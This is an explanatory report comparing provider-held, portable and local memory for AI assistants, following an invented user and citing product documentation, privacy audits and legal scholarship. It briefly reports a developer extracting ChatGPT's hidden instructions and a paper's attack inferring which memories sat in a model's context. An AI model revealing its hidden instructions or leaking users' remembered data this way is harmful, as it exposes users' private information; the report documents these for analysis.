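# Who should hold an AI assistant's memory, the user or the provider

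## What an assistant remembers and what it means to hold that memory

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on a very large amount of text to produce more text. Early assistants kept nothing from one conversation to the next. In February 2024 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, gave it a memory, which is information that an assistant keeps from earlier conversations and uses in later ones. Other assistants followed. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), a privacy audit of five assistants, notes that most now remember by default. Memory saves people from explaining their job or diet again every week. It also builds up a record of a person's life, and somebody decides what goes into it and what happens with it.

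At present, the company that runs an assistant (the provider) usually holds its memory. Users could instead carry their memory from one assistant to another, or keep it on their own device. Comparing these three arrangements is hard without first knowing what the memory consists of, which the word "memory" doesn't make clear.

### Stored text and an unchanged model

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. Telling an assistant about a gluten allergy almost never changes them, as Loomba and Leong explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (2026), an article for the law firm ZwillGen. Instead, the application saves a note and gives it to the model along with the user's question in a later conversation. The context is all the text a model receives when it produces an answer, including any saved notes. Even within one conversation,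 the application has to resend the earlier messages, or a summary of them, each time the user sends a new one.

The first version of ChatGPT's memory used a tool called "bio". The software developer Simon Willison got the assistant to print its hidden instructions, which described how the tool worked. The model could write to the tool any text it was meant to keep, and that text would then "appear in the model set context below in future conversations".

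In *Learning to Remember*, a survey of the field, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) distinguish memory stored outside the model's parameters, as text or database entries, from memory in the model's own internal states and weights. People have a better chance of tracing an item to its source and removing it when it is stored outside the model. Today's assistants rely on this outside storage, so there is a record for someone to hold. But a user's remark can also end up in the model itself. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models when a setting allows it. Reliably removing information from a trained model is still an open research problem.

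### One remark, followed for a year

Ruth, an invented user, runs the payroll at a haulage firm. In February a hospital calls her back for a second scan of a lump, and in March the doctors tell her it is harmless. From May she looks for another job without telling her employer. In October she falls out with her sister over who should look after their father. She talks all of this through with the same assistant.

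Her year is fairly typical of what people regret letting an assistant remember. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gathered 179 incidents from 146 people who had told an assistant something and later wanted it forgotten. They recruited only people with such an experience, so the numbers don't show how common the wish is. Health, career and family are among the researchers' fifteen categories, which differ from the usual categories of confidential data. Someone may be content for an assistant to remember which industry they work in, but not that they are job-hunting while employed.

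Late one night in February, after a long exchange about a letter from the hospital, Ruth types, "I can't cope with any more uncertainty this year."

The memory cycle starts when the system writes a record. Ruth could ask the assistant to remember something, but the system can also save things unasked, and it often rewords what it saves. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ChatGPT record in which "Give me bands like Nirvana" became "User likes Nirvana". Ruth's remark becomes "Ruth finds uncertainty hard to cope with and prefers stability." This leaves out the scan and the words "this year", so a remark about a bad month now reads like a trait. The new line is inferred data, a fact or guess about a person that a system derived and the person did not state.

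The next step is storing, and "memory" here covers several things that behave differently. Chat history is the full transcript of past conversations, including Ruth's own words and the date. Explicitly saved facts are separate short entries, such as "Ruth is allergic to penicillin", which stay the same until someone changes them. A memory profile is a short summary of the user that the system writes from chat history and other data. It can change without Ruth doing anything, and it contains the line about stability. Files are the documents she uploads or the mail in an account she connects, and in some designs the model also keeps its own notes in text files. There may be further copies that Ruth can't see. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems with lasting memory, mentions raw logs, cached prompts and embeddings, which are strings of numbers that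 represent the meaning of a text so that software can search for related texts.

In June, Ruth is offered a permanent post at roughly her present salary and a better-paid twelve-month contract at a firm she admires. She asks the assistant to compare them. The system selects stored items that seem relevant to her request and adds them to the context. Some systems search only when the model requests it, while others load a profile at the start of every conversation. Providers often insert these memories as a flat list of facts about the user, according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), so a worry from the hospital can appear beside a preference about work. The context for Ruth's request now includes her line about stability along with the two job offers.

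The answer recommends the permanent post and opens with the value of a settled income. Without the line in memory, the model might have asked about Ruth's savings first or laid out the two offers evenly. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of when models should leave a memory alone, uses the term "cross-domain leakage" for cases where a memory from one area of life inappropriately influences an answer in another where it is irrelevant. That may have happened here. The advice is good personalisation if Ruth really does dislike risk, but a mistake if she was only frightened in February. She is the person best placed to say which is true, but the answer doesn't prompt her to because it never mentions the memory.

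A memory can affect an assistant's answer even if the answer never mentions it. The 2026 paper *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* describes an attack that infers whether a particular memory was in the model's context. In one example, the attack did better than chance even though the answer never discussed the memory and a careful reader would have missed it.

In October the assistant draws on the same remembered line again. Ruth wants help with a message to her sister, and the draft smooths over the thing she meant to raise. Correcting the line once would have changed both answers. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who fixes a company's old name in one file, so that the assistant uses the correct name in every later conversation. An error left in the file would affect those conversations too.

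Ruth finds the line in November and deletes it. The transcript from February remains, and a system that builds profiles from chat history could derive the same line again. To remove a saved memory from ChatGPT, OpenAI advises deleting both the entry and the chat where the information first appeared, then clearing any other source that contains it. Even this may not remove everything. Jarin and colleagues gave five assistants the details of two invented people, deleted the memories and chats, waited 48 hours and asked again. When asked directly about each detail, ChatGPT still disclosed the right answer in 26.7% of its responses, compared with 0.6% for Claude and none for Gemini, although Gemini disclosed a little under indirect questioning. A model could guess some attributes, such as gender, but it could hardly have guessed a history of ulcerative colitis, which ChatGPT disclosed.

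### Six powers that "holding" runs together

During that year, the provider stored the assistant's memory of Ruth and its software determined the wording, but Ruth could delete a line once she had found it. Holding a memory covers at least six powers: storing the record, reading it, deciding what goes into it, correcting or deleting it, moving it elsewhere, and deciding which system may use it.

People who ask for "control" over an assistant's memory may mean different things. In the interviews for *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), five participants discussed a visible record of what the assistant stores and where the information in an answer comes from. Three cared about who could access the information and how long it lasted, and one of those three wanted control only over who could get into the account. The numbers are small, but a single "control" setting would not have satisfied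 all of these participants.

Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a feature for software developers, is the clearest example of one party storing a memory that another can also read. The model sends requests to create, open or change files, and the developer's application carries them out on storage that the developer controls. But the model writes the notes, and the contents of any file it opens enter its context, so the company that runs the model also receives the text.

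Users may be able to read much less than a system stores. Jarin and colleagues compared the two with recall of past chats switched off. ChatGPT's settings page displayed 39.8% of the personal attributes in the test, but the figure rose to 80.7% when the researchers also counted the assistant's answers to questions. In the same test, Gemini and Copilot displayed none. *HEAMS* (2026), a benchmark for memory systems, scores the ability to see a record separately from the ability to change it. A user may see an error but have no reliable way to fix it, or may be able to delete a record that never appears on the screen.

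Deciding what an assistant should remember is a matter of timing as much as permission. Ruth needed the assistant to know about the scan to explain the letter, but not to still know about it in June. Xu and colleagues base their proposal on this difference between using a disclosure now and admitting it to memory. Temporary chats already offer a version of this, but the user has to choose one before the conversation starts, and Ruth did not know then what she would type.

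A user's ability to move a record depends on being able to read it. In March 2026, Willison found that Anthropic's feature for importing memories from a rival assistant was a prompt that the user pastes into the old assistant, which then lists what it has stored. The user can transfer only what the old assistant lists. When Jarin and colleagues asked ChatGPT a general question about what it remembered, it named 31.3% of the attributes it had stored. Anthropic's prompt is more demanding than that question and might recover more.

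That leaves the power to decide which system may use the record. Ding and colleagues argue that who owns a record matters less than which authority currently permits it to affect a given action. This power can belong to someone who is neither the user nor the provider. A parent can manage some memory settings on a teenager's linked ChatGPT account, and an employer can switch off Claude's memory for all its staff. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude then stops using the entries but the provider keeps them, and staff can't view or delete them in their settings until the employer turns memory back on.

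### Three arrangements and four tests

Provider-held memory is stored on the provider's systems in a form the provider can read. Portable memory is memory the user can download, edit and give to another assistant, or keep in a store that several assistants read. Local memory is stored on a device the user controls. The table shows who has each power when an arrangement works as its supporters intend.

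| Power | Provider-held memory | Portable memory | Local memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing the record | Provider | Provider, with a copy for the user, or a shared store the user picks | User, on their own device |
| Reading it | Provider; the user sees what the provider displays | User, and every assistant the user gives it to | User; a provider sees only what the device sends out |
| Deciding what goes into it | Provider's system, with requests from the user | Whichever assistant is in use; the user can edit afterwards | Software on the device, under the user's settings |
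| Correcting or deleting it | User asks, provider carries it out | User, in their own copy; each provider, in any copy it keeps | User |
| Moving it | Provider, by choosing whether to offer an export | User | User |
| Deciding which system may use it | Provider, within the user's settings | User | User |

Actual products can combine features from more than one column. A provider that offers a decent export makes memory partly portable while keeping its own copy. If Ruth kept her profile on her phone but the model ran in a data centre, the phone would still send the provider the line about stability whenever its software classed that line as relevant.

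This report applies four tests to each arrangement. The first is user control, meaning how far people can exercise the six powers in practice, given the time and attention they are willing to spend. The second is manipulation, which means influencing people by exploiting their weaknesses or hiding the aim, rather than by giving reasons. The test is how much an arrangement would help someone do this using what the memory contains. The third is sycophancy, which means agreeing with users too much, flattering them or mirroring their views. The test is whether this increases as the record of a person grows. The fourth is oversight, meaning the ability of users, providers, researchers, courts or regulators to see what a system did and correct it. In Ruth's case, oversight would let someone find out why the assistant steered her towards the permanent post.

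## The case for memory held by the provider

Most people who use an assistant with memory already have that memory held by the provider, often without having chosen this. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all store it on company servers, and all three changed how it works or what users can see of it during 2026.

### What the three assistants keep

ChatGPT's memory began as a list of "saved memories", which OpenAI launched in April 2024 after a short trial. The model added to the list during conversations, usually because the user had asked it to. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 post announcing the current system, compares the old one to a person who takes a few notes and forgets everything else. The entries also went out of date. A user who had asked for dinner recommendations in Singapore could still get recommendations for Singapore after returning home.

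In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reads many past conversations and selects what to keep. For a year it ran alongside the list of saved memories because it wasn't good enough to work alone. The June 2026 version works alone and updates its entries as time passes, so a trip planned for July is later recorded as taken. OpenAI reports improvements on three of its own tests, which cover recalling facts about the user, following preferences and accounting for the current date. Users no longer have to ask ChatGPT to remember things, although some can switch back to the old list.

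Users see a memory summary, which they can correct by typing into it. The "Don't mention this again" control is easy to misread because it reduces how often ChatGPT refers to something but, according to OpenAI, doesn't delete the source. If Ruth had used it on the line about stability, she might have stopped hearing about stability, but the February transcript would have remained. ChatGPT can also list the past chats, files or emails that contributed to an answer. That list would have helped her in June, though OpenAI warns that it may omit some of what shaped the response.

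Claude's older memory was a single summary that the system rewrote every 24 hours. Claude now saves separate topics while the user is chatting, and Anthropic says the settings page lists everything Claude remembers. Unless the user opts in, Claude doesn't save information about health, race, religion, politics or gender identity. It never saves government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even if the user asks. This filter would probably keep out a note about Ruth's scan, but it might well let through "finds uncertainty hard to cope with", which mentions no illness.

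Gemini draws on the chats saved in a person's Google account. Its default on sensitive subjects is the opposite of Claude's. When memory is on, Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats to personalise its answers, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Users used to have to search old conversations to see what Gemini had concluded about them. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a new page that sorts those conclusions into categories such as work and relationships, lets users edit them and shows a history of changes. Google officially offers the page only to adult subscribers in the United States who use Gemini in English, but Keverenge also found it working on a free account outside the country, in a browser but not in the mobile app.

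Defaults vary by company and country. Claude's memory is on by default for every personal plan. Google announced the same default in *Use past chats to get more personalized responses* when it extended Gemini's memory to all users in Canada. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, however, Google cites users' consent as its legal basis for the feature, and users can withdraw that consent. Google lets users choose separately whether Gemini personalises its answers from Gmail, Photos, Search or YouTube. OpenAI's memory page doesn't give a default for personal accounts.

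All three assistants offer a kind of chat that adds nothing to memory. ChatGPT's temporary chats can still use existing memories unless the user picks "Unpersonalized" before the first message, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* says that Claude's incognito chats ignore memory but still have access to preferences the user has written out. None of the companies trains its models on these chats, unless a ChatGPT user later saves one as a regular chat. OpenAI keeps copies for up to 30 days, Anthropic for 30 days by default and Google for 72 hours.

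### What users gain

The simplest argument for memory held by the provider is that it takes no effort from the user. A user can switch from a phone to a laptop, and the assistant knows the same things on both. Anthropic's Claude shares one memory between ordinary chat and Cowork, its tool for longer tasks, but only when Cowork runs in the cloud. According to Anthropic, Cowork sessions that run on the user's own computer don't use memory. Another company might design this differently, but Anthropic's choice shows which version was easier to build.

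Keeping a record accurate also takes effort, because somebody has to notice that the trip is over or that the deadline has moved. Dreaming does this in the background for people who would never open a settings page. It could help somewhat with errors like Ruth's, but OpenAI's examples involve events with dates. A mood has no set end, and nothing in the line about stability indicated that it should expire.

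The second advantage is safekeeping. If Ruth loses her phone, the assistant's memory of her survives. Providers also employ security staff, and Anthropic encrypts memory entries in storage. Few people protect their own files as well. Memory held by the provider is therefore probably safer from ordinary loss and theft for the average person, but a fault at the provider can expose far more people at once than a lost or stolen phone. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations.

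Providers can also improve memory and the model together, since how a system stores information affects how well a model can use it. OpenAI cut the computing needed to run dreaming for free users to about a fifth, which it says allowed it to start offering them the feature. Those users benefit from engineering they could hardly do themselves. A company that runs both the memory and the model can also build in ways to check answers. Google says Gemini's "Try without personalization" option regenerates an answer without the personal information. Ruth could have used something like it in June to see whether the permanent post still came out ahead, though she would first have had to suspect that the memory was affecting the answer.

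A provider that can improve a memory system can also change its rules, as Claude's users saw in 2026. Deleting a conversation used to remove its contents from Claude's summary within a day, but under the new design entries remain after the conversations they came from are deleted. In August Anthropic warned employers that switching memory off for an organisation would permanently delete everyone's entries. By November switching it off left the entries in place, so a manager could no longer erase a whole staff's memory with one click. Anthropic considerately gave people until 9 September to export their old memory in case something had gone missing in the move, but the decision to move had been Anthropic's.

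The last advantage is that one provider is answerable for the memory. Google names the company responsible for Gemini in Europe, sets out its legal grounds for using people's data and takes requests to correct inaccurate personal information in answers. One order from a regulator could change how such a company treats millions of people. If Ruth's memory passed between three assistants and a separate store, she might first have to find out which of them wrote the line about stability. With one provider, she knows where to complain, though what she can demand depends on the law and the company's terms.

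### Training on what people say

Providers can use conversations to train new models, a purpose that has little to do with the person who had them. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, using questions based mainly on California's consumer privacy law. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. Four appeared to include children's chats. These findings are uncertain because the policies often left out essential information and the researchers had no access to the training itself.

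Anthropic joined this group late. Until 2025 it didn't train on ordinary users' chats by default. That autumn it asked them to choose whether to allow training, with the setting already on, and it extended the storage period from 30 days to five years for those who left it on. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the post that introduced ChatGPT's memory, had already said that memories could be used for training.

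What users lose by opting out of training depends on what else the setting controls. ChatGPT has a separate setting for training, so a person can opt out and still have an assistant that remembers. Gemini's main setting, Keep Activity, saves chats to the account, allows Google to train on them and gives Gemini access to Gmail, Calendar and other connected apps. Google turns it on by default for adults. The new Memory summary also requires it. A Gemini user who doesn't want to help train Google's models therefore has to give up much of what makes the assistant personal.

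People may read the chats too. Google has human reviewers look at a sample, after separating the chats from the user's account, and keeps reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes the originals. It advises people not to enter anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. The advice is sensible but hard to follow with an assistant marketed as knowing the user's life. In her February conversation, Ruth needed help with just the kind of thing Google advises people to leave out.

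Defenders of provider-held memory have a good answer to most of this objection, since a company can hold memory without training on it. OpenAI offers memory to its business customers and by default doesn't train on their content. Google leaves voice recordings and live video out of training unless the user opts in. A regulator could require the same opt-in for text, or require Google to split its setting in two, without moving anyone's memory. The objection is really to a default. Still, the defaults show what these companies tend to choose when left to themselves, and any defence of provider-held memory has to address that.

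### Seeing only a summary

Users can't correct memories they can't see, and OpenAI confirms that ChatGPT's memory summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary or drawn from sources it doesn't display individually. This fits the gap that Jarin and colleagues measured in their audit. Unsuitability is the most troubling of the three reasons because OpenAI doesn't explain it, and it could cover guesses about a user's state of mind, which a company might prefer not to show.

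But showing so little is a choice, and competitors have chosen differently. Anthropic promises a complete list. Gemini displayed nothing in Jarin and colleagues' test but now has a page that some users can edit. Summaries are also defensible, since few people would read a full account of three years of conversation, and a short page may do more good because people are more likely to check it.

But even a complete list of memories doesn't show everything an assistant can find out, because a provider can't list conclusions its model has yet to draw from material it still has. On paid plans Claude can also search old transcripts, so Ruth's February conversation could still inform an answer after she had deleted the line. Gemini's summary has a similar limit. To stop Gemini using something it learned from a connected app, Google tells users to delete every chat that contains the information and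 disconnect the app, because either one could supply it again.

This limit would apply to anyone else who held the transcripts, so it counts against keeping long histories more than against providers in particular. The objection to providers is that users have to trust what providers say about the rest. Anthropic's promise of a complete list may well be true, but Ruth can't check it from her settings page.

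### A legal duty of loyalty

Both objections arise because the provider writes the terms and the user can only accept them or leave. One proposal would let providers keep the memory but restrict what they may do with it.

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, set out the idea in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). A fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, is someone whom the law requires to act in another person's interest because that person has to trust them. Patients and clients have to reveal private things to get help, and can't easily judge what the professional does with the information. Balkin argued that many online companies are in a similar position and should owe their users similar duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty. Loyalty here means not using people's information against them.

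Balkin's argument was about social networks and search engines, but it fits assistants better. People post on a social network mostly for other people to see. Ruth described her scan to get help with a letter, which is much closer to consulting a professional. A duty of confidentiality would limit who else could receive the line about stability in her memory. A duty of care would cover its security and perhaps its accuracy. A duty of loyalty would bar the provider from using the line to sell her expensive income insurance during a bad week.

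What else a duty of loyalty would rule out depends on the version. Balkin's fairly modest version would let companies make money from personal data as long as they didn't betray the trust they had invited. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a stricter duty in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). Companies couldn't design products or process data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Balkin's duty would probably allow a provider to train on Ruth's chats if it told her clearly. Under the stricter duty, she could argue that a training setting that is on by default serves the company at her expense.

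The best-known criticism of the idea is *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) by Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia. They pointed out that most large American technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe their loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders. If a company makes its money by collecting data and holding people's attention, acting in users' interests will often cost shareholders money, and its directors can't be loyal to both. Doctors have conflicts of interest too, but a medical practice doesn't normally make its money by treating patients badly. Khan and Pozen thought that at a company like Facebook, the conflict came from the way the company made its money.

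Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors have to seek profits within the law. A company that obeys a pollution rule isn't betraying its shareholders, and neither is one that obeys a statute protecting its users. Andrew Tuch, another legal scholar, similarly defended the proposal, noting that financial firms have long owed duties to their clients while also answering to shareholders. This reply seems right on the legal point, provided that a legislature writes the duty down clearly. But a company would still be tempted to comply on paper while looking for the most profitable reading of "loyal", so the duty would be worth little unless someone could inspect what the company does.

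Corporate form has also changed since Khan and Pozen wrote. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, Delaware companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. This gives directors more room to favour users, but users cannot force them to, because Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue over that balance. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation.

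Khan and Pozen also worried that calling dominant companies fiduciaries would make them look trustworthy and weaken the case for reducing their power. Balkin's reply doesn't settle this. A fiduciary duty over memory would govern how a provider treats Ruth but leave her just as dependent on it. She would still face lock-in, the cost of leaving a service, because she would lose what the assistant has learned about her. A loyal provider might offer a good export tool, but the duty alone wouldn't create another service for her to move to.

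American health-privacy law gives some indication of how providers respond to stricter duties. Under the federal law HIPAA, a company that handles patient records for a hospital must sign a contract accepting legal responsibility for them. OpenAI signs such contracts for some products but excludes ChatGPT's improved memory. It leaves the feature off by default in the workspaces covered by these contracts and tells staff not to enter patient information when using it. Anthropic doesn't offer its new memory to organisations with HIPAA agreements at all. Supporters of a duty of loyalty can take some encouragement from this, since both companies evidently take legal duties seriously, though a sceptic would reply that neither has yet accepted this one for its newest memory. Providers can hold the feature back when that affects only a few hospitals. If the duty covered every user, they would have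 to accept it or give up memory altogether, and they would probably accept it because of the work they have put into memory.

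## The case for memory that users can take to another assistant

Supporters of portable memory would rather make it easy for users to switch assistants than rely on a duty of loyalty to restrain providers that users can't easily leave. They argue that if a user could take everything useful to a rival in an afternoon, her provider would have to treat her well to keep her, whatever the law required.

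Riley (2025) argues in *We Need to Control Personal AI Data* that companies have a reason to serve people well when dissatisfied users can switch to a competitor, and that lock-in weakens this incentive. Riley runs the Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), an organisation that builds tools for moving personal data between services. The article calls for users to have the right to transfer and delete the data that personalises an assistant.

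In *Protocols and Power*, a policy brief for the Social Science Research Council, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) expect the problem to grow. They argue that each conversation or uploaded file improves the assistant's answers, better answers attract more users, and more users produce more data. As the models become more alike, a company's knowledge of its users becomes the advantage that rivals can't match. They expect a company with this advantage to raise prices, weaken privacy or let quality slip, as they think the large web platforms did once growth slowed.

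The argument is partly a forecast. Riley conceded in August 2025 that lock-in wasn't yet stopping people from switching assistants. Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability*, from March 2026, describes users choosing an assistant for its maker's values, sometimes in reaction to the news. But someone with three years of memory has more to lose by switching than someone with three months. Competition also works only on what people notice. Ruth would notice a price rise, but she didn't notice the line about stability until November, so she had no reason to leave over it before then.

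### A copy, a transfer or a shared store

Supporters of portable memory have three designs in mind, and they give users different powers.

A user who downloads a copy of an assistant's memory can do what they like with it. But the copy is a snapshot, as the Social Science Research Council's *The Memory Walled Garden* (2025) points out, so later conversations don't update it. That is good enough for switching once, but poor for someone who uses two assistants in the same week. *Portable Memory*, a proposed file format, would at least make the copy easier to use. It consists of plain files that people can read in a text editor without an account, and a program that imports them has to preserve any parts it doesn't understand.

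In a direct transfer, Ruth would tell her old provider to send the data to the new one, without handling a file herself. The Data Transfer Project, open-source software that began in 2018, connects more than a dozen online services in this way. The Data Transfer Initiative said that direct transfers of AI data were still rare in March 2026, but it saw no plausible technical obstacle to them.

With a shared store, users don't have to move their memory from one assistant to another. They choose where to keep it, and several assistants read it and write to it. If Ruth's memory were in a shared store, every assistant that used it would get the mistake in the line about stability until she corrected it, but she would only have to correct it once.

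Moure and colleagues propose building shared memory stores on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a free standard that Anthropic developed. MCP lets any AI application (the client) request data or actions from any outside service that supports it (the server). An assistant normally acts as a client, for example when it fetches a document. Moure and colleagues would make it a server as well, so that a rival assistant could, with Ruth's permission, request the information it holds about her. Her memory could be stored in one hub, or stay with each assistant and be available on request. A system could also combine the two, with the most sensitive parts on her own device.

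Much of the software for portable memory exists, but it can't reach the memories people already have. The Social Science Research Council looked at five MCP memory servers in October 2025 and found that none could read the conversation history in the ChatGPT or Claude apps. They held only what someone had deliberately saved to them. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) notes that MCP standardises how programs find and communicate with each other but doesn't specify how they should represent a memory. One assistant might store Ruth's liking for stability as a fact and another as a guess with a date, and MCP would carry both without reconciling them. Moure and colleagues therefore want a "memory server profile", an agreed set of fields, permissions and consent rules.

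Researchers at Stanford have a similar project, the Human Context Protocol, which is still a proposal. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* describes a layer of personal context that users can control, move between tools and share "selectively by role, consent, and purpose". An assistant that helped Ruth with payroll might see how she likes her spreadsheets but nothing about the hospital. The lab's project page, *Portable memory*, adds that the protocol should preserve provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from. That could have helped Ruth a good deal, since a line traced to one night in February would have been easier to doubt.

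Companies may decline to take part. Zep, which sells memory software for AI agents, argues that AI companies see users' memory as their main competitive advantage and so have little reason to share it. Zep has a commercial interest in the issue, but Moure and colleagues agree that incentives are harder to fix than the technology. They point to European banking law, which makes banks give licensed outside firms free access to customers' account data when the customer consents. If persuasion failed, they would consider treating it as a violation of competition law when a provider forces users onto its own memory. They also acknowledge that open standards don't guarantee competition. Email and the web run on open protocols, but Google still dominates email and browsers. Even so, Gmail users can write to people on any other email service, and AI memory offers nothing comparable yet.

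### What a standard should include

Riley's article sets out five principles that DTI wants AI companies to follow:

1. Users can download their personal data in a structured, documented format, or have one service send it directly to another.
2. The right covers personal data, including data that customises the assistant, but not training data or the model itself.
3. Export and import tools follow an open specification, and companies that take data in also let it out.
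4. AI services communicate through open protocols, without unduly restrictive terms.
5. Companies that exchange data directly check each other's security and privacy practices.

DTI's definition of personal data is less clear about inferred data. It lists what a user provides, the assistant's replies, records of activity and information about the user that the service acquired elsewhere, but it doesn't mention conclusions the system drew. The second principle probably covers them, since the line about stability did customise Ruth's answers, but a reluctant company could argue otherwise. That would be harder to argue under the proposal by Moure and colleagues, who would require companies to share inferences that materially shape the user's experience and name AI memory as an example.

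DTI has also published a format for conversation histories, the AI Conversation Schema. According to DTI's *Open infrastructure*, it covers messages, context and metadata, so that another service can read a history without working out a private file layout. DTI started with transcripts because they are the most concrete kind of AI data. In *The shifting locus of AI portability* (September 2026), DTI acknowledges that transcripts leave out a lot. An AI agent that carries out tasks may also draw on stored preferences, files, tools and permissions, and DTI isn't yet sure where all the personal data sits.

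A shared format may matter less than it used to. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* suggests that an AI system might accept a file in any layout and interpret it, which would remove a problem that has taken up much of the group's time with other kinds of data. This seems plausible for transcripts. But an importer can't recover facts that the old assistant left out of the file, and current tools often depend on that assistant to write the file.

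### What the import tools of 2026 copy

Suppose Ruth had moved from ChatGPT to Claude in September, before she found the line about stability. Using the prompt in Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, she would have asked ChatGPT for every stored memory and anything else it had learned from past conversations, with dates where available and in her own words where possible. The prompt includes instructions not to summarise, group or omit entries, and to confirm at the end whether the list is complete. She would then have pasted the answer into Claude, which extracts what it identifies as the key information and saves it as separate entries for her to review.

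Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* advertises moving memory from another assistant as "one copy-paste". Jimenez (2026), in *Claude Import Memory Is Just a Prompt, Not a Migration*, objects that anyone could have done the same in 2023. That is fair, but such a simple method has the advantage of working without the old provider's cooperation. Its weakness is that either model can drop or reword an entry, ChatGPT when it writes the list of memories and Claude when it extracts from it.

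Some details may also be lost when Claude imports them. Anthropic warns that Claude focuses on work and may not keep unrelated personal details, and that imports are experimental and sometimes fail. Ruth's penicillin allergy might therefore be lost, while "prefers stability" might well be kept because it could pass for a fact about her working life.

Google announced two import tools on 26 March 2026. One works by copy and paste, as Anthropic's does. The other takes the user's full chat history as a ZIP file, and Sanglaji (2026), in *Make the switch*, says people can search and continue their old conversations in Gemini. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* gives instructions for files from ChatGPT and Claude. The tool accepts up to five files a day, with a limit of 5 GB, and an import can take up to a day.

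ChatGPT's official export contains conversations but not saved memories, according to *ChatGPT memory export*, a page by MemoryPlugin, which sells a memory add-on. Another seller, The AI Memory Method, lists the export's main files as the chat history, account information and the user's ratings of answers. To get their saved memories, users have to copy them from the settings page or ask ChatGPT to write them out.

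Pasting the list into Gemini would transfer Ruth's line about stability without the conversation behind it. Importing the ZIP file would transfer the conversation, including the hospital letter and the words "this year", but not the line. Gemini might draw the same mistaken conclusion from the transcript, but it would also have the evidence against it. That makes the transcript the better thing to move if Ruth is willing to share that much.

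Many people can't use either route. At launch Google excluded business accounts, users under 18 and everyone in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Google's *How to transfer your chat history into Gemini* (2026) promoted the tools in November, but Google's help page still lists those regions as excluded. Europeans have a legal right to take their data out of ChatGPT, but they can't import it into Gemini with Google's tools. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights group, argued in June 2026 that companies could do more about portability, and the Data Transfer Initiative agrees that imports need the most work.

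### Whether a moved memory still works

Even a complete copy of the memory might be less useful to a different model. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented people, each with a year of emails, messages, calendar entries and notes. A language model derived 48 items about each person from these records. Most were plain facts, such as an employer or a time zone, but six depended on the person's own definitions, such as who counts as an important contact. The researchers then replaced that model with one of similar size, a larger one or a smaller one. In each case, at least 97% of the answers that had been right were still right. Of the 41 items that failed, 32 depended on the person's definitions.

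The researchers also exported a memory in the Portable Memory format and loaded it into a second program. The imported memory worked as well as the original if the export included its "keys", which let the system detect when the data behind an item has changed. For example, if Ana is listed as an important contact because of her meetings with the user, the system works that item out again when the calendar changes. Without the keys, the second program detected no later changes. The list specified in Anthropic's prompt has dates and contents but nothing like keys, so Claude would have to learn of each change from a new conversation. Moving a memory between real competitors would probably also be harder than this test, because the two programs organised their data in the same way.

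In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) found bigger losses when a new model had to rely on an old model's notes. They gave two small models, Llama and Qwen, 48 scripted histories and asked 160 questions about each. The models answered from different kinds of memory, including fixed-form records, in which facts went into slots the researchers had set in advance, such as a project's deadline.

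| What the model answered from | Llama: correct answers | Qwen: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 71% | 91% |
| Passages retrieved from the transcript | 53% | 56% |
| Its own notes | 38% | 47% |
| The other model's notes | 48% | 34% |
| Its own fixed-form records | 85% | 99% |
| The other model's fixed-form records | 84% | 99% |

Qwen scored 13 percentage points lower with Llama's notes than with its own, while Llama scored 10 points higher with Qwen's. Qwen's notes were better, and in a preliminary check they kept 86% of the evidence that the questions required, against 65% for Llama's. How well a user's memory survives a move may therefore depend on the quality of the old assistant's notes, which the new provider can do little about.

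The loss from summarising was larger than the loss from changing models. Each model did about half as well from its own notes as from the full transcript. Goyal and Ray also tried to repair the notes after a switch, aiming for 90% of the accuracy the new model got from its own notes. They never reached that target from the old notes alone. With the original history, Qwen reached it for 34 of the 48 histories, at a median cost of about 76 cents each. Llama failed every time because it reached its output limit before finishing.

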